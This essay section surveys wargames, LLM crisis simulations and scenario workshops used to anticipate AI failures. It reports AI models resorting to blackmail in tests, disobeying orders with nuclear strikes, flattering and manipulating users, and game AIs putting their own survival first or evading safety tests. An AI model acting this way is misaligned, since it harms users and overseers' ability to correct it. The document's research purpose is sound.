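Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* alone, so everyone in it does what he expected them to do. In a wargame, other people make some of those choices. In Green's experiments, acting out conflicts made forecasts more accurate, and Schelling expected games to reveal moves that a lone planner would miss. Researchers and governments have acted out the future of AI hundreds of times, and some results of the first games can now be compared with later events.

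### A turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, one of the best-documented AI wargames, began in 2017 as an exercise that Avin tried with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. For two years it had hardly any rules. Players picked a role, such as a president or the head of a robotics company, and took any action they liked, and a facilitator decided the outcome. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports on more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 players.

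The first version of the game with proper rules dates from 2019. Eight people play in four teams of two. Two teams represent the United States and China, each with a president and a defence chief. The other two represent Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Tencent, a Chinese technology company, each with a chief executive and a head of AI research. A turn covers a year or two. The facilitator describes the state of the world, the teams negotiate, and each team then commits to its moves without seeing the others' choices. Each team may take two "policy actions", which can be almost anything from taxing a company to sabotaging a rival's computers. It also divides a limited supply of AI "talent" among research projects.

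These projects form a technology tree, in which a team must complete earlier technologies before it can start on later ones. Each unit of talent gives the team one die to roll, so investing more talent makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Teams can keep projects secret. The facilitator works out the results of all the moves together, using the teams' budgets and their scores for "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, then announces what has become public and tells individual teams the rest. In the debrief, the facilitator reveals whatever is still hidden, and players say what surprised them and which rulings they disagree with.

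The games can produce odd results. In one early game, 17.1 per cent of workers were unemployed by 2035 but mostly content, thanks to a universal basic income. China was preparing to found a small city on Mars. Somebody had built an AI with general, human-like abilities, and estimates of the probability that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

### What the facilitators noticed

In almost every game Avin and colleagues had seen by 2020, players put all their spare resources into more advanced technology, even when they could not say what they would gain and earlier advances had already caused trouble. Cooperation on safety was often necessary for a good outcome, and players agreed to it more readily if they had started early or an accident had frightened them. Many players were overwhelmed by the number of projects on offer and chose one at random or took the first that seemed good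 enough.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, cover 43 later games, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in total. They report that races destabilise the simulated world, that players make international agreements which then come under strain, and that cybersecurity and sudden crises can change the course of a game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes two more of their findings, that companies tend to stress safety to governments while neglecting it internally, and that governments that are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its system.

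These patterns come from the memories of the game's three senior facilitators. An expert in drawing out experts' judgements asked them structured questions about what they had learned. The facilitators had run the games as well as watched them, so the 43 games are not 43 independent observations. Statisticians correct for this clustering by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of games per facilitator and ρ is the share of the variation between games that comes from who ran them. If each facilitator ran a third of the games and ρ was 0.3, the 43 games would be equivalent to 43 ÷ (1 + 13.3 × 0.3), or about nine independent ones.

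The rules made a race very likely, so they may have influenced the findings even more than the facilitators did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the game "specifically deals with conditions resembling a race", and one of its two purposes is to make people aware of catastrophic risks. In the 2019 version, teams could spend their talent on research or on products, and had no obvious reason to leave it unused. The designers made talent scarce to create rivalry. They also sped up technological progress, partly for drama, and they warn players about this in every debrief.

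Players' behaviour is more informative when it does not follow from the rules. Players acting as chief executives often reassured a president about safety and then neglected it, though nothing in the published rules required this. Players also founded organisations and invented products that the designers had not provided for. Someone could measure how much the rules contribute by changing one of them, for instance to let teams save their talent for later, and playing the game again with similar people.

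### Racing outside the game

Theorists had described the race to build powerful AI before anyone played it in Intelligence Rising. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first such AI. Each team has a level of skill, c, and chooses how much care to take, s, on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking care slows a team down, so its speed is c − s. The fastest team wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Adding teams can make disaster more likely. Letting the teams know how skilled they and their rivals are also makes it more likely, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can catch up by taking less care. Few players would have guessed this second result.

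Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit the pattern. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety rules to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That month it also released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. Jacob Coxon's accusations on leaving Anthropic in October 2026 also suggest that companies take safety less seriously than they claim. But outsiders can't easily check how a company sets its priorities, and some evidence suggests the opposite. For example, Anthropic's own staff found and published the evidence that its models would resort to blackmail in tests.

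Governments have become more involved too. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked an order that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. That summer his administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, offered four AI companies defence contracts worth up to $200 million each, and took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. Gruetzemacher told Axios that races in the game are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, adding, "that's exactly what we're seeing right now". He said this six weeks after Trump took office, so it doesn't count as a prediction.

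No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop a deployment, which is the most dramatic pattern in the game. The game also has little that resembles the British government's part in the hacking incident of July 2026. UK AISI, a body responsible for safety, helped cause that accident through the way it set up its test, and none of the eight roles in the 2019 version is a safety tester.

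### Starting in April 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on tabletop exercises when writing *AI 2027*, and other people have since played a version of the game. *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, Parzival's invitation to a session in Munich, quotes the scenario team's description of it. The game starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with the development of superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war.

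Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, played the AI in one of these exercises. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, he recalls about a dozen people around a table, including a US president and a man who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each round took half an hour and covered a few months. Adler rolled dice to find out what his character valued. It put its own survival ahead of humanity's good whenever the two conflicted, though it was not evil. He points out that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than he did.

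Most games end in superintelligence, but this is weak evidence that the real world would end up there, because the AI's abilities in the game grow at the pace that *AI 2027* forecasts. The game also cannot show whether the world will ever reach the game's starting position. It is more useful for exploring how people and AI systems might behave if the world does.

Players have reported a few surprises. In one exercise, the AIs were all misaligned and refused to build more capable successors because they did not expect to be able to control them. In the published story, each generation of AI helps to build the next. The players' reasoning follows from Bostrom's argument about goals, since an agent that wants one thing has reason to fear a more powerful agent that wants another. Yet this possibility came up only in the game, despite the months of thought behind the story.

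Another game produced a failure mode that companies could check for now. Its AI had values based partly on OpenAI's published rules for its models, so it would generally obey its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user message. When a power struggle broke out inside an AI company, much depended on who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions. A company could find out in an afternoon which of its employees can change a system prompt without anybody noticing. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss related dangers in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), so it is doubtful that the game was the first to identify this problem.

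In the same game, the companies' safety tests checked for flagrant misconduct and missed an AI that wanted power but had scruples about how to get it. The player who described this admitted they didn't know how to build a test that would have caught it.

Players of these games acknowledge their weaknesses. The person running the game has to judge clever plans quickly, and an AI character may persuade the people at the table more easily than a real AI could persuade a government. Players can also miss good moves. When a reader of *AI 2027* suggested several strategies for the characters, someone involved in the exercises agreed that they were plausible but said none had come up, perhaps because the players lacked imagination.

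### Exercises for officials

Officials can seldom spare a whole day, so exercises for them tend to be shorter and more tightly scripted. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the institute has run hundreds of simulations of crises that advanced AI might cause. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one simulation, Robot Insurgency, beginning in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing senior members of the US National Security Council.

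In the first turn, a cyberattack strikes vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. Because the designers scripted these events, the exercise can show only how people would respond, not how likely a loss of control is or how it might begin.

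Smith and colleagues put attribution (working out who carried out the attack) first among their findings. But the designers had deliberately withheld the attacker's identity and listed this uncertainty among the challenges players would face. The players contributed the reason it mattered so much. They wanted to mobilise at once to deter China from moving against Taiwan if China was responsible, but they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. Doing both would be very hard, and a wrong guess could ruin the chance of cooperation.

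All four groups wanted a back channel to China set up in advance and a way to shut down particular machines instead of everything at once. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous robots themselves. One group noticed that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the communications everybody planned to use to coordinate the response. Nothing in the published script points to this flaw in the crisis plan.

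Only one of the four groups spotted the flaw, which is a good reason to run an exercise many times. If each group has a 25 per cent chance of noticing such a flaw, a single group will miss it 75 per cent of the time, but ten independent groups will all miss it only about 6 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁰). More runs help less if the players think alike, and 33 of the 50 people in these four runs were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

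RAND has since run another scenario more times. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report with the same main title, describes ten exercises with 119 participants in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model backed by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model that anyone can download. The players worried about turning against a national champion and about controlling downloadable models, but the designers had built both problems into the scenario.

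A less predictable finding was that the officials spent much of their time debating whether they were facing a national crisis. They had no agreed threshold for declaring one. They had no baseline assessment of which systems were most exposed to attack, so they could not decide what to protect first. These are failure modes of governments, described in enough detail to fix, and the fixes would be useful even if the next large cyberattack did not involve AI.

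Canada's Privy Council Office helped host a full-day exercise in spring 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report based on the exercise by the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls its findings preliminary but recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios. One day of discussion among invited experts is weak support for that recommendation, though other evidence might justify it.

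Girven, one of Shenk's co-authors at RAND, writes that the aim of these exercises "is not prediction but preparedness". By that standard, their value depends on whether anyone acts on the results.

### Games whose outcomes are known

The most famous testimonial for wargaming comes from Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. He told the Naval War College in 1960 that officers there had played out the war with Japan so often and in so many ways that nothing surprised them, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics towards the end of the war". The historian Michael Vlahos counted 136 strategic games at the college between the world wars, and Japan was the enemy in 127 of them.

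The course of the war makes Nimitz's claim hard to accept. Off Savo Island in August 1942, Japanese ships attacked at night and sank four Allied heavy cruisers while suffering little damage. The Americans did not yet understand how far Japan's best torpedoes could travel. In *Learning War* (2018), Trent Hone describes how much the US Navy had to change its methods after heavy losses in the night battles around Guadalcanal. Nimitz was also looking back across 15 years, and almost any event will resemble something in 127 games. His remark leaves out which possibilities the players had considered likely or prepared for.

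There is better evidence that the games improved American strategy. Norman Friedman argues in *Winning a Future War* (2017) that the games helped persuade the navy not to rush its fleet across the Pacific, because ships that did so in play arrived damaged and far from any dockyard. The navy planned a slower advance from island to island instead. That lesson came from repeatedly working out distances, fuel and repairs, which a staff officer could have done without an opponent, though perhaps less convincingly.

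Japanese officers held a wargame before the battle of Midway in 1942, and it has become a standard warning about umpires. Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, two naval officers, recounted after the war that dice gave American bombers nine hits, which sank two Japanese carriers. The admiral in charge reduced the nine hits to three, which saved one carrier, and later brought the other back for the next part of the game. Japan lost both carriers and two others in the real battle. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully show in *Shattered Sword* (2005) that Fuchida is an unreliable witness, so the details may be wrong. The game also wasn't quite right about the cause, because its bombers came from Midway itself, while those that sank the Japanese carriers in the battle came from American carriers.

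The SIGMA games were more accurate forecasts but achieved less. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff held them in the 1960s to explore what might happen in Vietnam. H. R. McMaster recounts in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) that in two games in 1964, gradually increasing the bombing of North Vietnam did not break its will. In the games, the United States was drawn into a larger war, and public support was likely to weaken. Senior officials, including the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, took part in the second game, held that September. The United States began sustained bombing of the North in March 1965 and landed its first combat troops within days.

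SIGMA correctly showed in advance how bombing would fail, but a State Department study led by Robert Johnson early in 1964 had also concluded that bombing was unlikely to work. The game therefore added little that analysis had missed, and acting out the failure in person did not stop officials from going ahead. People who dislike a game's result can always attribute it to the umpires or the opposing team.

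Crimson Contagion, an American exercise that ran from January to August 2019, is the closest parallel to RAND's work. In its scenario, tourists returning from China bring home a new strain of influenza that kills 586,000 Americans. The *New York Times* obtained a draft report dated October 2019 and described its findings the following March. Federal agencies had argued over who was in charge, states had been confused about when to close schools, and the country could not make enough protective equipment, all of which happened again with COVID-19 within months.

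The officials running Crimson Contagion had too little time to fix such large problems before the pandemic. But most of the weaknesses it found were chronic and already known. Dark Winter had exposed conflicts between state and federal authorities 18 years earlier, and the 2009 influenza pandemic had used up much of the national stockpile of masks, which the government never fully replaced. The exercise also assumed the wrong kind of virus, and its main findings do not seem to have included one of the worst early failures of 2020, the faulty test kits that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent to laboratories.

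RAND's Robot Insurgency produced similar requests for clearer responsibilities, backup systems, and plans written in advance. The requests are sensible, but the record suggests officials will need more than an after-action report to carry them out.

### When language models play

In some recent wargames, language models take the place of human players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which the CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with the agency, studied how people and conversational AI can work together.

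Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models act as national leaders in a simulated world. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all five escalated early on. The models took peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally took violent or even nuclear action. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained with human feedback. It once explained a diplomatic decision by reciting the opening text of *Star Wars*. Rongwu Xu and colleagues (2025) later tested 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed their supervisors' orders by launching nuclear strikes.

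In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set up a more elaborate contest between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear-armed superpower in a crisis. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then secretly chose its actual one. It had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without any ranking. Occasionally an accident replaced its choice with something more extreme. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns.

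Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself as two. The table converts Payne's percentages into counts out of 14.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike, or went further | Chose all-out nuclear war | Reached it through an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

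Only one of the three all-out wars was a model's own choice. The game's accident rule caused the other two, but GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign in those games, so a small accident was enough to start all-out war.

Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may have made models unable to capitulate or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. But every game had a winner, so the models may have avoided concessions simply because they were trying to win. Payne's tournament had no human players, who might have avoided them too. An earlier comparison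 by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which Payne cites, included national security experts and found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of the six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Without a deadline it was also passive and lost every match against another model. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different plots, so time pressure may not fully explain the change. In one game with a deadline, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, predicted that it would hold back anyway, and lost. Mythos 5 showed a similar gap between what it recognised and what it did.

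Unlike RAND's exercises, which explore how people might respond to AI, Payne's tests the models themselves. Researchers can observe what GPT-5.2 does in an invented crisis instead of having to imagine it. The result is a hypothesis that an engineer can check, for instance by giving a model the same task with and without a deadline. It is less clear what these games reveal about human leaders, because a model that escalates may be copying strategists and novelists in its training data, and it has never had anything to lose.

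The results also depend on how people set up the game. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a separate comparison of seven models, which were most aggressive when playing the United States. In the paper's own experiment, escalation fell substantially after two simple, non-technical changes to the game that Rivera and colleagues had used. A defence ministry that wants to use such a model should therefore test it with the exact instructions it will receive in service, and retest it whenever they change.

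## Speculative design, scenario-writing workshops and lists of wild cards

Only one of the four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency game noticed the flaw in everyone's communications plan. If useful ideas are this rare, organisers have reason to ask many more people, including some who are neither analysts nor officials. Designers, social scientists and teachers have developed ways to do this that cost much less than a wargame. They usually ask participants to imagine *harms*, meaning bad consequences for somebody. A harm is a failure mode only if the description also explains how it comes about, and many of the harms people imagine in workshops lack that explanation.

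### Living with four robots

The designers Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby did much to establish speculative design. In *Speculative Everything* (2013) they contrast design that solves problems with design that finds them. Their project *Technological Dreams Series: No. 1, Robots* (2007) started from the question of how people might relate to robots at home, which could be their servants, equals or dependants.

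Dunne and Raby made four robots that look nothing like people and gave each a temperament. The first, a ring, moves to the electromagnetically quietest part of the room whenever somebody turns on a television. The second turns to face anyone who comes in and becomes agitated if they get too close. The third guards its owner's data and requires a long stare into the eyes before granting access. The fourth is clever but can't move, so its owner must carry it. They showed the robots with a film of someone living with them and left viewers to draw their own conclusions.

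In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported that popular companion apps answered roughly 40 per cent of users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as guilt or appeals to stay, which makes Dunne and Raby's needy robot look prescient. But people had already responded to a needy machine in 1996, when the Tamagotchi, a toy that demanded constant care, came out. The robot is also needy because of its body, whereas companion apps have a commercial reason to keep people talking. Dunne and Raby weren't trying to predict a product or measure what viewers learned, so the project is evidence only that an object can prompt a good question.

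Academic researchers have tended to take up such questions late. Of the 59 computing papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, 21 were mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later. The ten papers that mainly looked for threats covered technologies that were popular at the time: smart homes in 2019, virtual and augmented reality in 2022 and 2023, and AI in 2024. So probably few of them described an AI failure before other researchers did.

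### Three hundred words about the news

Lists of AI harms mostly come from experts or from reviews of what experts have written. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) criticise this practice, starting with who is in charge of identifying the impacts, and propose scenarios as a remedy. They had already tried this in *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), for which they recruited 156 people across the European Union through an online panel, split equally among news consumers, content creators and technology developers. Each wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead, in which generative AI harms the news. Participants earned £11, and the best tenth got £2 more. The researchers discarded 20 off-topic stories and 17 that a machine had probably written, which left 119.

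All three groups wrote about fake news and lost jobs, which newspapers were already discussing. They differed more on other subjects. News consumers wrote most about addiction and mental harm, and mainly developers brought up hacking. Kieslich and colleagues compared the stories with existing expert lists, including the one by Weidinger and colleagues, and found that the stories covered economic pressure on people in the media, and the moral choices that follow from it, more than the lists did. In one story, a writer named Alejandro knows the AI may be unreliable and has to choose between using it and doing slower research of his own.

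Alejandro's dilemma is close to a failure mode because it explains why someone who knows better might publish an error. But the problem was already known. Weidinger and colleagues had listed damage to job quality and creative work, and in January 2023 the technology site CNET had to correct many of its AI-assisted financial articles. The story added a person and a motive, which might help an editor recognise the problem.

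The writers also missed AI's harm to the environment, which experts had listed but none of the 119 stories mentioned. When nobody in a sample of *n* mentions something, 3/*n* is a rough upper limit on how often similar people would mention it, here about 2.5 per cent. The instruction to write about the news probably explains much of the gap, but any organiser has to give some instructions.

A second study, *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), analysed stories about personal chatbots by 106 people in the United States, who this time could write about good effects too. Benefits to individuals appeared in 47 stories and harms to individuals in 40, but only 5 stories described a benefit to society, while 26 described a harm. Kieslich and colleagues argue that worries about what it means to be human go beyond earlier assessments, which deal mostly with tangible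 risks. That may be true, but such worries are too general to test for. Some stories were more specific, describing characters who came to depend on a chatbot and withdrew from other people. One writer expected chatbots to turn people away from religion, and another thought birth rates would fall.

The researchers do not report flattery as a theme. Several writers instead praised chatbots as companions for people in distress, a setting where GPT-4o's tendency to agree with its users worried people most a year later. Østergaard's 2023 editorial came closer to describing this danger than any theme from the 106 stories did.

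Neither study tested whether the writers learned anything. The researchers judged novelty by comparing themes with lists they had chosen. Neither study had a control group, such as people who listed harms without writing a story, so it is unclear whether writing the stories made a difference.

Researchers have since used language models to write the scenarios. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had GPT-4 write stories about AI harming the news, then rewrite them as if the European Union's rules on labelling AI content were in force. Ratings from 234 people suggested that the rules would reduce harms to jobs and well-being but do little about hacking or social division. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) applies the method to other measures, such as requiring publishers to provide tools that identify AI-generated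 articles. The weakness of this method is that the ratings measure how people react to the model's prediction of how well the law works, and that prediction may be wrong.

### Pitching an episode of "Black Mirror"

The television series *Black Mirror* takes current technologies a step further and shows the harm they might do. *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination* (Klassen and Fiesler, 2022) describes a classroom exercise that Casey Fiesler based on this idea. Small groups of students pick a technology or an issue, such as biased algorithms. They consider where it might lead, who might suffer and whose story would make the best warning, then pitch an episode on a slide that imitates a streaming service's menu. Finally, they discuss what people could do to prevent that future, which the exercise calls a "Light Mirror".

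Some of the students' plots are specific enough to compare with earlier events or warnings. Most of the instructors' examples seem to date from 2020 or 2021.

| Imagined failure | Earlier case or warning | Same cause? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI interviewer rejects an autistic applicant who avoids eye contact | Disability researchers had criticised video-interview software by 2019 | Yes; class readings on AI and hiring inspired the students |
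| A diagnostic app that has replaced doctors fails to recognise a pandemic | A Michigan hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after COVID-19 changed its mix of patients | Largely, though the hospital's system gave false alarms |
| An AI meant to reform an offender leads them back into crime because that increases consumption | Wiener's warnings about badly chosen goals, 1950 and 1960 | Yes, in general terms |

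These examples show that students can identify a plausible cause, but not that they can do so before anyone else has. That is reasonable for a course meant to teach known problems. Klassen and Fiesler interviewed 12 instructors, most of whom had used the exercise and two of whom had invented similar ones. The instructors called it fun and engaging, and several thought it helped students connect different parts of the course. These are impressions from people who had volunteered to talk about a method they liked, and nobody tested the students.

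Evidence about standard impact assessment forms is slightly better. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), teams of students filled in one of three forms for an imagined video chatbot and answered questionnaires before and after. Their answers gave preliminary evidence that the forms had changed how they saw the risks. A fairer comparison would have the same class use the forms for one system and the *Black Mirror* exercise for another.

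Who takes part probably also affects the plots. None of the plots that instructors recalled involved race, and most instructors said that their classes had few Black or Indigenous students or other students of colour. Klassen, Mendy and Fiesler (2026) reported on workshops that combined the exercise with Afrofuturism, a movement that imagines futures for people of African descent. The episodes from these workshops dealt with survival, resistance and social justice.

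### Software that suggests harms

A developer trying out an idea for an AI product will not hold a workshop first. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees before building a tool for such developers. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered possible harms while writing instructions for a model.

An earlier tool, AHA!, addresses this with a grid. The user describes a planned system, and the tool combines each group of people it might affect with each common kind of AI error, such as a false alarm. Each combination becomes a short vignette, and crowd workers or a language model describe what harm might follow. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) collected 4,113 possible harms for five planned systems in this way. People and the model together identified a wider range of harms than either did alone, which suggests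 that each was missing some. Nine professionals who tried AHA! said that it found harms they would not have thought of, but it also left them with a great deal to review. The grid is close to hazard analysis, so the extra harms it found are partly due to a systematic procedure.

Farsight works inside the program where a developer writes instructions for a model. It shows news reports of related incidents and draws a tree of possible uses, the people each use might affect and the harms they might suffer. For a toxic-text detector, it listed screening job applicants as a possible use, which surprised many users. One user then reasoned that the detector might reject applicants from under-represented groups and undermine a company's efforts to hire more of them.

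Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 people. Each participant spent ten minutes listing harms from an email summariser, then practised on a toxicity detector with Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide based on a Microsoft procedure and a published list of harms. They then spent ten minutes listing harms from an article summariser without help. The Farsight group named 2.4 more harms the second time, and the group with the simpler version named 3 more. The group with the written guide named slightly fewer. The study does measure learning, but only minutes after the practice and on a very similar task.

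It is less clear whether the extra harms were worth identifying. Seven raters, four of whom had co-written the paper, scored how likely and severe the harms were, and the averages did not change significantly. But the raters hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Scores that noisy could easily have hidden a real gain or loss in quality. The raters also did not score novelty.

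The tools may also change what people look for. Before using them, most participants started from the system's faults, such as a wrong summary, and worked out who they might harm. Afterwards, more started from a use and the people involved. That broadens the search, but a developer still needs someone to ask how the system could produce a wrong summary.

Language models can also leave gaps. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) used harms from news coverage as a baseline and found that models trained to follow instructions, including GPT-4, neglected some categories of harm. A model that covered every category would still only have matched what journalists had already reported. Models may also recycle familiar plots from their training data.

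Later tools were mostly designed to engage people better or to base suggestions on real cases. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is about developers who regard responsible AI (RAI) as irrelevant to their work. It proposes "sticky stories", accounts of harm that a system of AI models writes to be concrete, severe and surprising. In a trial with 29 practitioners, these led people to spend longer looking for harms and to recognise a wider range than ordinary stories did. This is among the better evidence that how a story is told affects what developers notice. But a generator designed to produce severe and surprising harms builds in the good-story bias that Bostrom described, so a team would still need another way to find dull harms.

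*ECHO* (2025) also uses stories written by a model. It combines two fields, five kinds of bias and four roles to make 40 vignettes. Participants choose the harms they see from a fixed list, which makes their answers easy to compare but rules out finding a harm that is not on the list. *RiskLens* (2026) looks for ways to transfer lessons from documented incidents to other systems. This could be very useful to developers, who may well not have heard of those incidents, but by design it starts from failures that have already happened.

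*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) is the best recent test of AI help in a group. The researchers ran ten workshops with 54 people, who considered a companion chatbot and a system for allocating donated kidneys. AI help improved the quality of the chatbot assessments, including how plausible and unusual the impacts were, but did little for the kidney allocation ones. That is discouraging, because a team building a specialised medical system is less likely to know all the dangers from everyday experience. Participants used the AI less while thinking up ideas than while sorting them and planning responses. Govers and colleagues recommend that early on, the AI offer hints rather than answers, and only when people are stuck.

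Under the rules of one of their methods, surprising ideas can be lost. In a Futures Wheel, a group writes a development in the middle of a page, asks what would happen next and adds the answers in rings. In Govers and colleagues' version, an impact goes into the first ring only if everyone finds it plausible, so the group could leave out the best idea of a nurse who alone knows how a ward really works. Groups looking for unknown failures would do better to record a lone objection and check it later.

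### Lists of improbable events

Those tools start with a planned system, whereas a list of wild cards starts with events. The American futurist John Petersen collected about 80 of them in *Out of the Blue* (1997), from an asteroid strike to a pandemic. He scored each event's potential impact using factors such as its speed, its reach and people's vulnerability to it. For the most serious ones, he asked what might give early warning and what people could do in advance.

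One item on Petersen's list is the arrival of self-aware machine intelligence. It barely describes a failure mode, because it doesn't specify what the machine would do wrong or why, so an engineer could not test for it. An early-warning sign would not help much either, since researchers still disagree about how to recognise self-awareness in a machine. The item might have prompted a planner in 1997 to come up with more specific questions of their own.

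The European Commission later funded iKnow, a project to make such lists more rigorous. It ran from November 2008 to October 2011 and cost about €1.1 million, according to *IKNOW*, a copy of the official record. WBC-RTI.info's *iKnow Project* lists Rafael Popper of the University of Manchester as the project's leader. Contributors added wild cards and *weak signals* (early hints that a wild card might be coming) to an online bank, and experts assessed them in surveys. Examples in CORDIS's *Preparing for the unknown* include severe flooding across Europe and the loss of the internet.

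In its case for funding on CORDIS, the Commission's research database, the project described methods for detecting wild cards and weak signals as "woefully underdeveloped". It said most futurists used wild cards to wake up an audience and did not follow through, because little of the analysis was formal enough for others to reproduce.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many events on Petersen's list or iKnow's have since happened. A label such as "low probability" makes the lists hard to check, because no outcome can contradict it. Numerical estimates would be easier to check. If a planner gives each of 80 events a 1 per cent chance per year, each has about an 18 per cent chance of happening within 20 years, so about 15 should happen. A count of two or forty would suggest that the planner's estimates were badly off.

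Even a wild card that comes true may not have been a new idea. COVID-19 matched Petersen's item about an epidemic, but public health researchers had been warning of pandemics for decades before he wrote it.

### Fiction to order

Organisations also commission stories from professional writers, and Marshall, Jennings and Anderton write in *Science Fiction for Hire?* (2023) that such collaborations used to be sporadic but seem to be growing dramatically. France's defence ministry ran one of the best known, the Red Team. From 2020 to 2023, about ten science fiction writers and illustrators imagined threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060. Officers and academics worked with them to keep the scenarios plausible, and the ministry kept some of the results secret.

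In one of the public scenarios that bears on AI, from 2021, people live in "safe spheres", filtered versions of reality that they share with the like-minded. After a biological attack, the army struggles to evacuate residents who don't perceive the same danger. That summer Kokotajlo also imagined an internet divided into separate worlds, and his version did not come true. The two ideas are probably similar because everyone was reading the same news about polarisation. Agreement between groups that imagine the same future is therefore weak evidence for it. The French scenario does suggest that an evacuation order may fail if many people distrust its source, a possibility that emergency planners could examine now.

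The ministry has published books of the scenarios but does not seem to have published an evaluation. Some of the stories may have changed a plan or a purchase, but secrecy prevents outsiders from finding out.

The instructions given to workshop participants can exclude failures from the start. Stanford HAI's *Stories for the Future 2024* (2025) describes a day-and-a-half workshop in which 11 filmmakers and AI researchers worked in pairs to turn research papers into scenes. The organisers wanted new narratives about AI, so they ruled out scenes about AI as a threat or about whether it is a person. This removed the two most familiar plots. An organiser looking for failures could instead ban only robot uprisings and ask for scenes in which something goes wrong.

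*AI Vignettes Project* (2021), from the research group AI Impacts, describes an effort to write plausible histories of how AI might develop. Its main purpose was to check whether abstract views about AI, whether they end in extinction or safely, could be turned into a concrete sequence of events. At a two-day online workshop in June 2021, participants wrote vignettes and criticised one another's. They did not need literary skill or realistic views, since the idea was to write something down and improve it. Some could come only to criticise.

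If several capable people try to turn a theory into a plausible story and all get stuck at the same step, that step deserves scrutiny. One person's failure is weaker evidence, because that writer may just lack ideas. A successful story shows only that its author and critics noticed no contradiction.

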